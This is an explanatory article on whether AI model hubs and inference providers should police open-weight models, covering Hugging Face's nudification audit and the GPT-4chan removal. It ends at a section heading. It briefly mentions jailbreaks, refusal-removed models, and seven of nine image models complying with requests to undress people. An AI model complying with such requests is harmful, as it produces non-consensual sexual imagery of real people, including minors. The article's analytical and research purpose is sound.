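# Open-source objections to policing AI model hubs and inference providers

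## What hubs and inference providers do, and what policing them would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers produced by training, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Someone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without further help from the company that made it. People usually find these models on a model hub, a site where users upload and download models and datasets. Those without the hardware can use an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers and returns the outputs to customers.

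Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so some governments, campaigners and AI developers want hubs and inference providers to police models. This approach, called downstream enforcement, places safety duties on those who store, run or adapt a model after its release, as well as on its original developer. Many open-source developers, researchers and civil-liberties advocates object to it.

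The best-known hub is Hugging Face, a company founded in New York in 2016. In August 2023 it held about 300,000 models. By July 2026 it held over 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, an investigation by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) for the research group AI Forensics. A Space is a demo that lets visitors run a model in the browser. By December, the company's *Hub documentation* listed more than 3 million models and 2 million Spaces. Spending one minute on each of the July 2026 models would take one reviewer about 23 working years.

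Other hubs include Civitai, which specialises in image generation, and GitHub, which mainly stores software but also holds models. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, the platform scholars Gorwa and Veale (2024) define a hub by whether outsiders can upload models. By that test the image generator Midjourney is not a hub, because its customers can query its models but cannot easily add their own.

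### One model from release to use

OpenAI alone controlled gpt-oss-120b, a conversational model, until its release. The company chose the training data, trained the model to decline certain requests, and could have kept the model file private.

Then OpenAI uploads the weights to a repository, a version-controlled folder on Hugging Face. The uploader decides whether the repository is public and who may download from it, but Hugging Face may remove content at its sole discretion under its *Terms of Service* (2022). Under the same terms, an uploader who makes a repository public grants every other user a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use and adapt the contents through the service.

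Download ends that arrangement. If Hugging Face deleted the repository tomorrow, every copy on a private disk would go on working.

Someone who has a copy of a model can change it. A derivative model is one made by further training, merging or editing an existing model, and most of the reasons for making one are mundane. Among the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2023, Gorwa and Veale found a speech recogniser that a Brazilian PhD student had adapted from a Facebook model. Some derivatives are refusal-removed models, altered so that they no longer decline requests; users call these "uncensored" or "abliterated". The person who makes a derivative controls it. The hub can act only if that person uploads it, and then only on the copy on its own servers.

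Customers can also use OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b without running it themselves, by sending prompts through Hugging Face to one of the 18 services listed in its *Inference Providers* documentation, including Hugging Face's own. Hugging Face picks the fastest provider by default, but a customer can choose one, such as Groq. Requests normally pass through Hugging Face's servers, but customers who supply their own key for a provider send requests to it directly. Either way, the provider receives every prompt and produces every answer without OpenAI's involvement, so it can refuse a request, keep a record or cut a customer off.

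The developer of a closed model can disable it for every user, but nobody can do that to an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

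### The forms of policing, from lightest to heaviest

"Policing" covers measures that have little in common beyond the company that must carry them out. Roughly in order of weight:

| Form | What the host has to do |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | Write rules and act on the breaches it notices |
| Notice and takedown | Take complaints about specific material, judge them, and remove what is unlawful |
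| Duties on uploaders | Tell uploaders which safeguards they owe, and sanction those who ignore them |
| Gating | Hold back a download until the user gives a name, accepts terms or wins approval |
| Scanning uploads | Inspect every file, before or soon after it goes public |
| Filtering prompts and outputs | Inspect each request and each answer while the model runs |
| Liability for what a hosted model does | Predict harm, insure against it, or decline to host |
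| Ban on a class of models | Recognise every member of the class, renamed and altered copies included, and keep it out |

Hubs already do much of what is listed in the table's upper rows. GitHub, for instance, bars projects that are designed for, or encourage, the use of AI tools to make extremist propaganda, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which includes AI-made nude images of real people. Its staff judge each project in context, including how its makers configure and market it, but they only have to assess what is on the project's page.

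Under notice and takedown in the European Union, a host becomes liable for unlawful material once it knows of that specific item and fails to act swiftly, as Gorwa and Veale explain. The notice must be precise enough that a diligent company can recognise the illegality without a detailed legal inquiry. American law shields hosts from liability for most kinds of user content, with copyright as the familiar exception. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, any user can report a repository for ethical, legal or other reasons, and the report opens a public discussion. Notice and takedown works well enough for a pirated file but less well for a model, because the complaint may concern something the model could produce but has not yet produced.

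Hubs make uploaders responsible for part of the policing. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee, no-mad, told the owner of a Space that they were responsible, as its provider, for keeping it within the law, even if they might not control how visitors used it. The employee asked for guardrails and warned of action if nothing changed. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's content policy also imposes a broader duty on uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse before they post anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

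On Hugging Face, a model's author can choose to gate it, which means users must request access. According to Meta's *Hugging Face* instructions for its Llama models, users fill in personal details, accept the licence and wait up to a few days for approval. But gating does little to stop someone who is willing to lie. Hubs did not verify contact details when Gorwa and Veale studied them, and the two thought the practice might be "friction theatre". Gating also doesn't control what people do with a model after they download it.

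Scanning models for malicious code is routine. Researchers at the security firm Protect AI had found over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025, War on the Rocks reported. But a model's learned behaviour is stored in its weights, where hidden behaviour is very hard to detect with an ordinary code review. To find out what each upload can do, a hub would have to run and test it. Gorwa and Veale suggest a simpler method, which is to search model descriptions for telltale words and send the matches to human reviewers. This only catches uploaders who advertise what their models do.

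A company can filter only where it runs the model, because a hub that just stores the file receives no prompts. Where models run on Hugging Face, filters are rare. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative task, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the source code of those that output images or video. Only 3% checked outputs, and none checked prompts or input pictures. The audit covered only code written by the Spaces' creators, so it would have missed a filter elsewhere in the system. But the same investigators found that seven of the nine leading image-editing models they tried would undress a person in a picture on request.

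Liability would make hosts responsible for the result rather than for completing a list of tasks. In 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Hosts would have had to vouch for software they did not train and could not fully inspect, and many would presumably have dropped the models. The White House's AI framework of August 2026 instead left already released open models alone.

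Bans differ mostly in how they define what they cover. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited AI systems designed to make non-consensual sexual imagery, along with systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. Axios reported that the US Commerce Department has weighed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect cut off American access without a licence. Such a listing would cover a developer's harmless models as well as any dangerous ones.

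### The case for downstream enforcement

The argument starts from the fact that developers cannot control model weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Objectors concede both points in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July defending open models, signed by more than 250 companies and other organisations. A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw in a published model can issue a better version but cannot withdraw the old one.

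Developers also can't see how people use their open models after release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who seeks no ban on open weights, points out that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to such models or to monitor their use. Unlike the maker of a closed model, the maker of an open one can't notice that a user keeps asking about pathogens and close the account. Only a company that stands between the weights and the user could notice.

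There are few such companies of any size, so a regulator can find them even if it cannot find every scattered copy of a model. Gorwa and Veale call Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy because universities, companies and amateurs all distribute their work through it. Traffic estimates from 2023 put Hugging Face at about 18 million visits a month and Civitai at 25 to 30 million.

Defenders of enforcement can concede that it wouldn't stop an expert with a private copy, because much misuse is casual and casual users depend on the convenience that hosts supply. Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces that returned only an error message, and logged visitors' requests for one week. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. An AI model sorted the requests, with human checks on a sample,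 and the investigators could not tell how many of the people pictured were real. Still, these visitors were using a free web page where a filter would have stopped them, and some would not have tried elsewhere.

On this view, the duty belongs with the host because the host is the last party able to act and sometimes earns money from the activity. The argument assumes that nobody can recall weights, which is beyond dispute, and that a few hosts reach most users, which is plausible but less certain. The evidence for the second premise is catalogue sizes and visitor numbers, which don't measure the share of all use that passes through those hosts. That premise could also stop being true if policing drove people away.

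### Who objects, and what they have at stake

Open models are especially valuable to researchers because, unlike closed models, they can be modified and studied from the inside, argues Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser. He told Axios, in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". His concern is losing access altogether, so a takedown rule for nude images of real people would do little to raise it.

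Civil-liberties advocates care about who gets to decide what people may publish. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech in American law, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. Private removals raise a related concern, since a user who loses a model because of a company's decision may be unable to challenge it in court.

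Hobbyist creators stand to lose their own work and the collections they have built from other people's. When Civitai tightened its rules on images of real people in 2023, one user spent an hour downloading celebrity models before they could be removed and protested, "There is something called fan art." Plenty of fan art is harmless, but a substantial share of Civitai's traffic came from people making or viewing pornography, and models of real people made it easy to produce pornography without the subject's consent. Campaigners therefore object to some of the same models that hobbyists want to keep.

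The last group, the companies that host or sell open models, has money at stake. The signatories of the July letter include Hugging Face and six of the outside inference providers it lists (Baseten, Cohere, Featherless AI, Fireworks AI, Groq and Together AI). These firms would have to build the filters and bear the liability. They argue that premature restrictions would stifle competition or push innovation overseas. Their letter opposes prohibition but does not argue against takedown rules or output filters. In *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face staff accept responsibility, as hosts, for potentially amplifying harm. Closed-model companies also have a commercial interest, because they stand to gain from scrutiny of their open rivals. Critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest firms.

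These groups make four arguments against policing hubs and providers. First, it has a chilling effect, in which researchers and security specialists give up lawful work because they fear a penalty or a removal. Second, hosts will remove lawful models if they are punished for leaving a bad model up but not for taking a good one down. Third, individual developers and small hosts may be unable to meet duties that a large company can. Fourth, people who want a forbidden model will get it from a venue with weaker rules and perhaps nobody to receive a complaint.

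## Whether a host is responsible for what a model can do

Most objections to policing hubs assume that a host is neutral infrastructure. On this view, Hugging Face is like a postal service that carries other people's files, and whoever misuses a file should answer for it. According to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026), the AI industry treats the site as "neutral plumbing". If that assumption is true, policing makes the company answer for what strangers do. Otherwise, the drawbacks of policing are still arguments against badly designed rules, but they don't justify the host doing nothing.

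In the summer of 2022, Hugging Face had to take a position on this question before it had a content policy that covered the case. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher, had trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He ran the resulting chatbot on the board, where it posted over 30,000 times, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Gorwa and Veale recount that chief executive Clément Delangue called the experiment inappropriate but was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors run or deploy it with a click. Staff later blocked access completely, and one user complained that "a model is a tool". Delangue's offer distinguished between storing a model and running it, and a host that runs a model can see and stop far more than one that only stores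 it.

### Content and tool at once

Platform law developed around posts and files. A moderator can see all of a photograph and usually judge it by what it shows. Gorwa and Veale argue that models fit poorly into this arrangement because a model can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool.

Generative models memorise some of their training data. Researchers test for this by giving a model the opening words of a passage it was trained on and checking whether it continues with the words that came next. GPT-J, the open model on which Kilcher built GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training data by this test. Gorwa and Veale compare such a model to a compressed archive. They argue that if a simple prompt recovers an illegal text, the host is in effect hosting that text, because otherwise anyone could distribute CSAM or pirated books by packing them into a model.

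Courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled largely against Getty Images in its case over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's photographs. DWF's *Tech Data Insights* (2025) described the decision as a major ruling in favour of AI. The same month, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised.

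A model can also reconstruct information without repeating anyone's words. It may imitate a living artist's style or assemble a biography from scattered facts. Gorwa and Veale give the example of someone whose professional profile and old posts in an online queer community are both public, but who never expected the two to be linked. Hugging Face often can't see the training data, and even if it could, its staff might not notice the problem until the model had made the connection.

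A host concerned about how people use a model can consider its intended use, act on realised misuse once it learns of it, or judge potential use, meaning whatever the model is capable of. Gorwa and Veale match these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (liability without fault). Intended use is the easiest to judge because the uploader has usually written it down, often in the model's title or description. Realised misuse mostly happens elsewhere, so the host needs evidence from outside its own site. Potential use covers many models, since an image editor that can remove someone's jacket can probably also remove their shirt, and judging it requires testing and foresight.

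Some British law already applies to material because of how it could be used. The law on child abuse images covers computer-made pictures that look like indecent photographs of a child, as well as data that a computer can convert into one. Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that such data would sometimes include a generative model. They also think that a language model able to paraphrase a bomb-making manual would probably fall under counterterrorism law. For intimate images of adults, the law in England and Wales concerns the image itself, and it is unclear when a model would count as an image it could produce. That might happen when someone publishes a prompt alongside the model, or as soon as the model is able to produce the image.

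### How the law uses role and knowledge

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A service normally keeps this immunity even if it hears about a defamatory post and leaves it up. The immunity does not cover information that the service helped to create or develop. It also does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims.

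This protects the hub fairly well when it only stores a model, because the uploader provided the weights. Responsibility is less clear for an image made on the hub's computers. The visitor supplies a photograph and an instruction, the Space's creator supplies the code, another developer trained the model, and Hugging Face's hardware generates the image. Whether the company has then helped to "develop" the image is an open question in American law. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to delete an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. That duty applies to published images but not to the models that make them.

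The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses a notice-and-takedown rule that ties a host's liability mainly to what it knows, but the host's role also matters. A host must remain neutral to keep its exemption from liability, and can lose it by playing an active part that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it. The DSA also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor everything a host stores, so a law that made Hugging Face test every upload for every possible harm would probably conflict with it. Hosts that voluntarily search for illegal material in good faith are protected, which weakens the argument that a company is safer if it never looks.

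The heaviest DSA duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks, fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). GitHub claimed 11 to 12 million in August 2023. Hugging Face published no comparable figure, and Gorwa and Veale thought its user base was probably much smaller. They point out that user counts suit social media better than hubs, because a model usually reaches the public through a few developers who build on it. A hub counts a developer who downloads a model as one user, even though that developer may put the model in front of a million people.

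Smaller hosts still have obligations, such as applying their own terms proportionately. ConductAtlas' *DSA Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement for EU Users* records that Hugging Face's content policy lets people in the EU go to a certified settlement body if they remain unhappy with a moderation decision.

Two other European routes to liability, the EU's AI Act and data protection law, are less certain. When the Act was still a draft, Gorwa and Veale thought a hub might count as a "distributor" under it, but that this would conflict with the rules protecting hosts of user uploads. On data protection, DWF reported in late 2025 that the EU's Court of Justice had held an advertising platform responsible for a user's post because the post contained sensitive data. A model trained on photographs of a named woman and offered for making nude pictures of her raises a similar issue, although an advertisement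 is much easier to read than a set of weights.

The biggest gap is that existing law leaves unclear what a host must know about a model before having a duty to act. Seeing the file is normally enough with a photograph, but with a model the duty could begin when the host knows that the file exists, that it can produce fake nude images of real people, or that somebody has used it on a particular victim.

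### Storing a model

Version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion was among the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2023. The hub can see the file, its description, its licence, the account that uploaded it and the number of downloads, but not what people ask the model to draw. It can stop new downloads from its own servers by gating or deleting the model, but it can't block only the abusive uses. The neutrality premise holds up best here. Someone misuses nearly every capable image model, so knowing this in general does little to help a host decide what to remove.

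A model made to undress people looks technically like any other, but the uploader often advertises its purpose. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people by searching the metadata, or descriptive information, attached to uploads on Hugging Face and Civitai. A hub could run the same kind of search on its own catalogue.

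404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025) described a collection of models designed to recreate real people's appearance. Such a model can also produce an ordinary portrait, so the likeness alone doesn't settle what the model is for. The purpose of some other uploads is clearer. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (June 2026) reported on LoRAs, add-on files that adjust an image model to produce a specific result, in this case realistic nude images of well-known American political figures.

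Once somebody reports such a file, the hub has specific knowledge of it as well as evidence of intent. In another investigation, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, which concerned teenage celebrities, Transformer sent Hugging Face the models' addresses. The company removed some and left others up. It may have had reasons for keeping the rest, but it could no longer say it didn't know about them. "We only store files" is therefore not a reason to keep distributing a purpose-built model, even though the hub cannot stop copies already on private disks.

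### Running a Space: the AI Forensics audit

A stored model does nothing until someone runs it. A Space, which is a hosted demo, runs on computers that Hugging Face supplies, either free or for an hourly fee. The source code of a public Space is usually open to inspection, and prompts and pictures pass through the company's machines even though the creator's code handles them. Hugging Face can also switch a Space off, which stops the demo for every visitor. Someone determined could copy the code and run it elsewhere, but would need a suitable computer and some skill.

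Bouchaud and Semenzin examined how people use that arrangement in an audit that AI Forensics published on 28 July 2026. They focused on sexual images of real people who had not consented, and took no position against pornography or AI-made sexual images as such. Their evidence came in three parts.

The first was the code review, which covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. The language model GLM-5.2 found output checks in only 3% of them, or roughly 15, and no checks on prompts or input pictures. Those few typically used a function that comes with Stable Diffusion, which flags explicit images and returns an error instead. Nearly all the Spaces therefore lacked a basic filter that was readily available, though it would be a crude fix because it blocks a consensual nude as readily as an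 abusive one.

Missing filters would matter little if the models themselves refused, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that rank highest by default on Hugging Face. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain six-word instruction to make that person topless, with no attempt to trick the model. Seven of the nine complied. Stan reports that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. A test of nine models with one instruction can't give a failure rate for the whole site, but it shows how little effort the leading tools required.

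The third part was the week-long log of requests to Spaces that returned only an error message. The investigators gave those Spaces no sexual branding and told users not to send personal information or material they had no rights to. The 1,081 distinct submissions came in 33 languages:

| Kind of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 790 |
| Seeking to undress or otherwise sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
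| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

The remaining submissions were mundane edits, such as removing a background or restoring an old picture. Of the people whom users tried to undress or sexualise, 95% were women. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people, so a blocklist of celebrities would have protected very few of those targeted.

These numbers rely on an AI classifier, Google's Gemma 4, and it is unclear how many of the people pictured were real. The experiment also covered only one kind of tool, and its results can't be applied to Spaces that transcribe speech or translate text. To protect privacy, the investigators recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they counted requests rather than people. A visitor who saw the error message and tried again in different words would have counted twice, and people seeking sexual images may have been more persistent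 than people trying to restore a photograph.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they did not market their Spaces as sexual. That seems reasonable for Spaces that advertise nudity but doubtful for image editors in general. Even if the proportion were half as large, visitors would have made hundreds of requests in a week to undress or sexualise someone, using demos that nobody had promoted. The requests involving minors are the hardest for a neutral host to dismiss, since a working Space would have produced the images on Hugging Face's equipment.

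The investigators also found user-written pages on the site that compared undressing services by price and by how well each preserved the victim's face. Because those pages are ordinary text, a hub can moderate them as any forum would, without deciding what a model is.

### Hugging Face's reply and the detection prototype

Hugging Face's response is known mainly through Hassan's letter, which cites reporting by *WIRED*. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools used safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

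That claim has a serious argument behind it. Spaces run whatever code their creators write. One Space may take a typed sentence and another a sketch or a sound file, so the company has no single point where it could filter them all.

AI Forensics responded on 5 August with a prototype that tests the Spaces rather than their users. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a system that automatically queries an image-editing Space and checks the output in two ways. It looks for sexual content, using software that detects exposed body parts or classifies the whole image, and it compares the face in the output with the face in the original. The Space fails only if the output is sexual and the face still matches, because a sexual image that doesn't show an identifiable person is not NCII.

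The method depends on querying Spaces automatically. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a framework for building AI demos with an interface for automated queries. Their system found multiple Spaces that could undress people in images, and Bouchaud and Semenzin called the approach technically feasible in the update announcing the system.

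Hugging Face could test the most popular image editors, tell the creators of those that fail to add a filter, and pause those whose creators refuse, all without reading visitors' prompts. This does not refute the company's reported statement, which was about inspecting every user's traffic, but it does make the statement a weaker defence.

The prototype has gaps. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Software that looks for nudity can miss requests to put a clothed woman in a sexual pose, and some visitors made such requests. The system also misses fake nudes of celebrities made from a text description alone, since there is no original face to compare. Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rates, and nothing prevents a creator from changing the code after passing the test.

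The consequences of failing matter even more. Seven of the nine leading models complied with the investigators' instruction, so a rule removing every capable Space would take down much of the site's general-purpose image editing. Requiring a filter would leave those tools in place.

### What officials have asked and done

Hassan, the Joint Economic Committee's senior Democrat, wrote to Delangue on 30 July and requested answers by 20 August. She asked what review a Space goes through before it opens to the public, how many Spaces Hugging Face has identified as capable of making NCII, and how many it has removed. She also asked whether the company ever tried to filter prompts or outputs and, if so, what prevented it, and how a person shown in such an image can notify the company. Her last question was who, among Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside provider,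 is responsible for preventing misuse. A full reply would test the neutrality premise better than anything published so far, but the company does not appear to have answered publicly.

France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the DSA and to AI Act provisions due to take effect on 2 August (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). As far as public reporting shows, it has not announced any formal step against Hugging Face since then.

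The Commission's investigation of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, suggests that the slow pace extends beyond hubs. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users had Grok alter photographs of real people in late 2025 and early 2026, and that at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children spread on X as a result. Writing the week the EU's ban on nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed more rules or better enforcement of existing ones. X is large enough to carry the DSA's heaviest duties. If the Commission struggles with X, a smaller host with lighter duties will be no easier.

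### Paid inference and customers' privacy

An inference provider has the weakest claim to neutrality. It selects the models it offers, charges for running them and can refuse any request. It also cannot easily plead ignorance, because its machines must process each request to answer it.

This objection is about privacy. To filter prompts, a provider has to inspect what its customers send, which may include medical notes, unreleased code or a client's legal papers. Many providers advertise that they keep none of it. DeepInfra says on its *Data privacy* page that it holds inputs only in memory while processing them and deletes outputs after delivering them. Hugging Face says on its *Security & Compliance* page for routed requests that it keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days but stores neither the request nor the response.

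Such promises are compatible with some filtering. A program can check a prompt in memory, refuse it and retain nothing, which exposes no more of the customer's data than running the model would. But the provider can't see patterns across requests. A filter that keeps no records can catch a request to undress someone in a photograph, but it will miss a customer who spreads a dangerous project over fifty innocent-looking questions. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to OpenAI's models, notes that under OpenAI's "zero data retention" policy customers' content stays out of the logs used to monitor abuse. American providers that learn of apparent CSAM must also report it, so a provider whose filter detects it can't simply discard the result.

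The objection is strongest where a customer rents a private machine. Hugging Face says on its *Security & Compliance* page that it stores no customer payloads on its dedicated Inference Endpoints, and it recommends that organisations use a private connection that never touches the public internet. A hospital might choose an open-weight model for this privacy, and compulsory screening would take away much of that benefit. The objection is weaker for a free image editor open to anonymous visitors, who have no comparable promise of confidentiality to lose. An automatic check that keeps no copies could stop the kind of requests that AI Forensics recorded there.

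## The chilling of research and defensive security work

The chilling-effect argument is that a rule against abusers can also stop researchers who want the same material for better reasons. Some useful research requires models or data that look dangerous, and hosts can't reliably tell researchers from abusers. If a host is penalized for serving an abuser but not for turning away a researcher, it will remove the material or refuse the request. Research then suffers, partly because some people drop projects before anyone refuses them access.

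A lot of useful research needs offensive or harmful material. People who build hate-speech detectors need a lot of hate speech for training, and The Gradient, an AI magazine, lists four research projects that used language models to generate it. *RAD Database and Paper-Core Evaluation Data* is a collection of harmful requests published by the developers of a 2026 defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Hawkins and colleagues could trace more than 15 million downloads of deepfake models because hubs, chiefly Civitai, listed those models publicly. But a researcher's need for access doesn't mean everyone must have it. None of the four hate-speech projects released a model trained to generate hate speech, and they still produced new methods or data for others to use.

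A host learns almost nothing about a user from a single download or prompt. Asking for a name, an employer and a description of the project helps it tell researchers from abusers, but checking the answers takes staff time.

The claim that fear of penalties drives removals can be tested, at least roughly. If it is true, the research material that hosts remove should mostly involve copyright or federal crimes such as possessing CSAM, areas where Section 230 gives American hosts no immunity.

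### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan, the best-known removal of a model with some research value. Yannic Kilcher had built the model over about three months by fine-tuning GPT-J on a dataset that academics had already published. The dataset covered three and a half years of posts on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, according to *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022). Kilcher ran one bot on the board and then nine more. Over two 24-hour periods, their messages made up roughly a tenth of the board's traffic. Users suspected a government agent or a team of people until they noticed that many of the messages were blank. The model had learned from people who posted pictures without text, but the bots couldn't attach pictures.

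On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the experiment. He also released the model's weights, code for running it on a server, and a website where anyone could chat with it, but he did not release the bots' code. The model's documentation warned that it would very probably produce racist, sexist and antisemitic text, and recommended strict limits on any real-world use.

Kilcher called GPT-4chan "the most horrible model on the internet" and the bots a prank. He also claimed that the model scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. According to The Gradient, that result meant little because all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test. A model that had forgotten some misconceptions, and so answered more randomly, would score better without being more truthful. A later re-creation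 called Yotsuba also gives reason to doubt that this kind of training makes a model more truthful. frzr-labs trained a newer model on posts from the same board, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.3 to 48.5.

The critics mostly objected to the bots and the open release, not to the training. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, commented in *Decision to Post*, a thread that KCramer opened on the model's Hugging Face page. She wrote that she saw nothing wrong with building and testing such a model, but she condemned experimenting on people who had not consented, on a forum popular with teenagers, and then releasing the weights to anyone who wanted them. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers later signed a statement, circulated by Percy Liang and Rob Reich, that condemned the deployment.

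Kilcher replied by asking for one concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. This is a fair test of a release, because a model that gives abusers no new options does little extra damage. But he asked within days of publication, before anyone could have collected much evidence. The Gradient pointed out that a model already trained to produce hate speech would save work for someone building a harassment bot, even if they could eventually have built it without the model.

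In the thread, Clément Delangue said Hugging Face had at first kept the model because it could show the field how a model trained on such data behaves and expose weaknesses in existing benchmarks. He said it might also help researchers study parts of the web that large language models already learn from. Oakden-Rayner wanted registered access instead, as with sensitive medical data, and other users urged the company to withdraw the weights until it could offer that. Staff rushed out a gating feature on 7 June and soon afterwards disabled downloads. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, they had tried to design a gate that would admit people only for research.

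These events give some support to the chilling argument. The company's chief executive thought the model was useful to researchers, but the company withdrew it from everyone because it had no working way to limit access to researchers. However, staff acted after the model's author had misused it in public, so they had evidence of what it could do. They were also under criticism from other researchers, rather than the threat of a legal penalty.

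The documented harm to research was small. One user complained in the thread that the model would no longer load and that they wanted it for research. Another, Aspie96, replied with links to copies of the files on GitHub and of the weights on the Internet Archive, so the first user could still get the model, as could anyone planning another bot. By then people had downloaded the original more than 1,400 times.

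### What researchers lost in 2025 and 2026

Few safety, bias or security researchers have publicly documented losing a model or dataset because a hub judged it dangerous. The clearest recent removals of research material had other causes.

In January 2025, Hugging Face disabled its main copy of MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems that researchers use to test mathematical reasoning. Art of Problem Solving (2025), a maths education company, had complained that the problems appeared to be pirated from its learning platform. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* still gives a copyright notice as the reason. The removal broke other people's evaluation code. In a GitHub discussion started by Chenxi622, a contributor suggested on 10 January that users switch to a copy under the account of the research group EleutherAI, so researchers lost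 some time but could still use the benchmark.

Kaggle, a site for sharing data and running machine-learning contests, also removed a dataset over copyright. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that the dataset contained images used without permission from a Canadian dental journal, including one of a young girl. The journal contacted Kaggle, which had deleted the dataset by July 2026. Several papers had relied on Kaggle's problematic health datasets, so research probably gained from this removal.

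Mark Russo, an app developer, lost much more. Google suspended his accounts after he uploaded NudeNet, a widely used research dataset, to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. He reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation but could not get back into his accounts for months, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. NudeNet holds more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed that some showed child abuse. Taking the dataset down was plainly right, but Google failed to tell an innocent developer from an offender. Because this happened on a private storage service, it only illustrates how hub policing could go wrong.

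All three removals involved areas where American law puts hosts at legal risk. This fits the prediction about penalties, though three cases can't establish a pattern. Hosts face much less legal pressure over models modified to stop refusing requests, and those have multiplied. The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new models without guardrails on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. Security researchers who want such a model currently have many available.

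Few cases have been documented, either because policing does little damage to research or because hubs have done too little policing for the damage to appear. The growth in unguarded models makes the second explanation more likely, so past experience is a poor guide to what strict rules would do.

A count of removals also leaves out researchers who never started a project. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes this problem on social media, where researchers often depend on a platform's official data feed. Some may hold back work based on data they collected independently for fear of losing that feed. The danger is worth taking seriously, but the paper presents it as a possibility and gives no count of abandoned projects. The access losses it does document came from business decisions rather than safety rules. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used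 to study its networks, and X ended affordable access for academics.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

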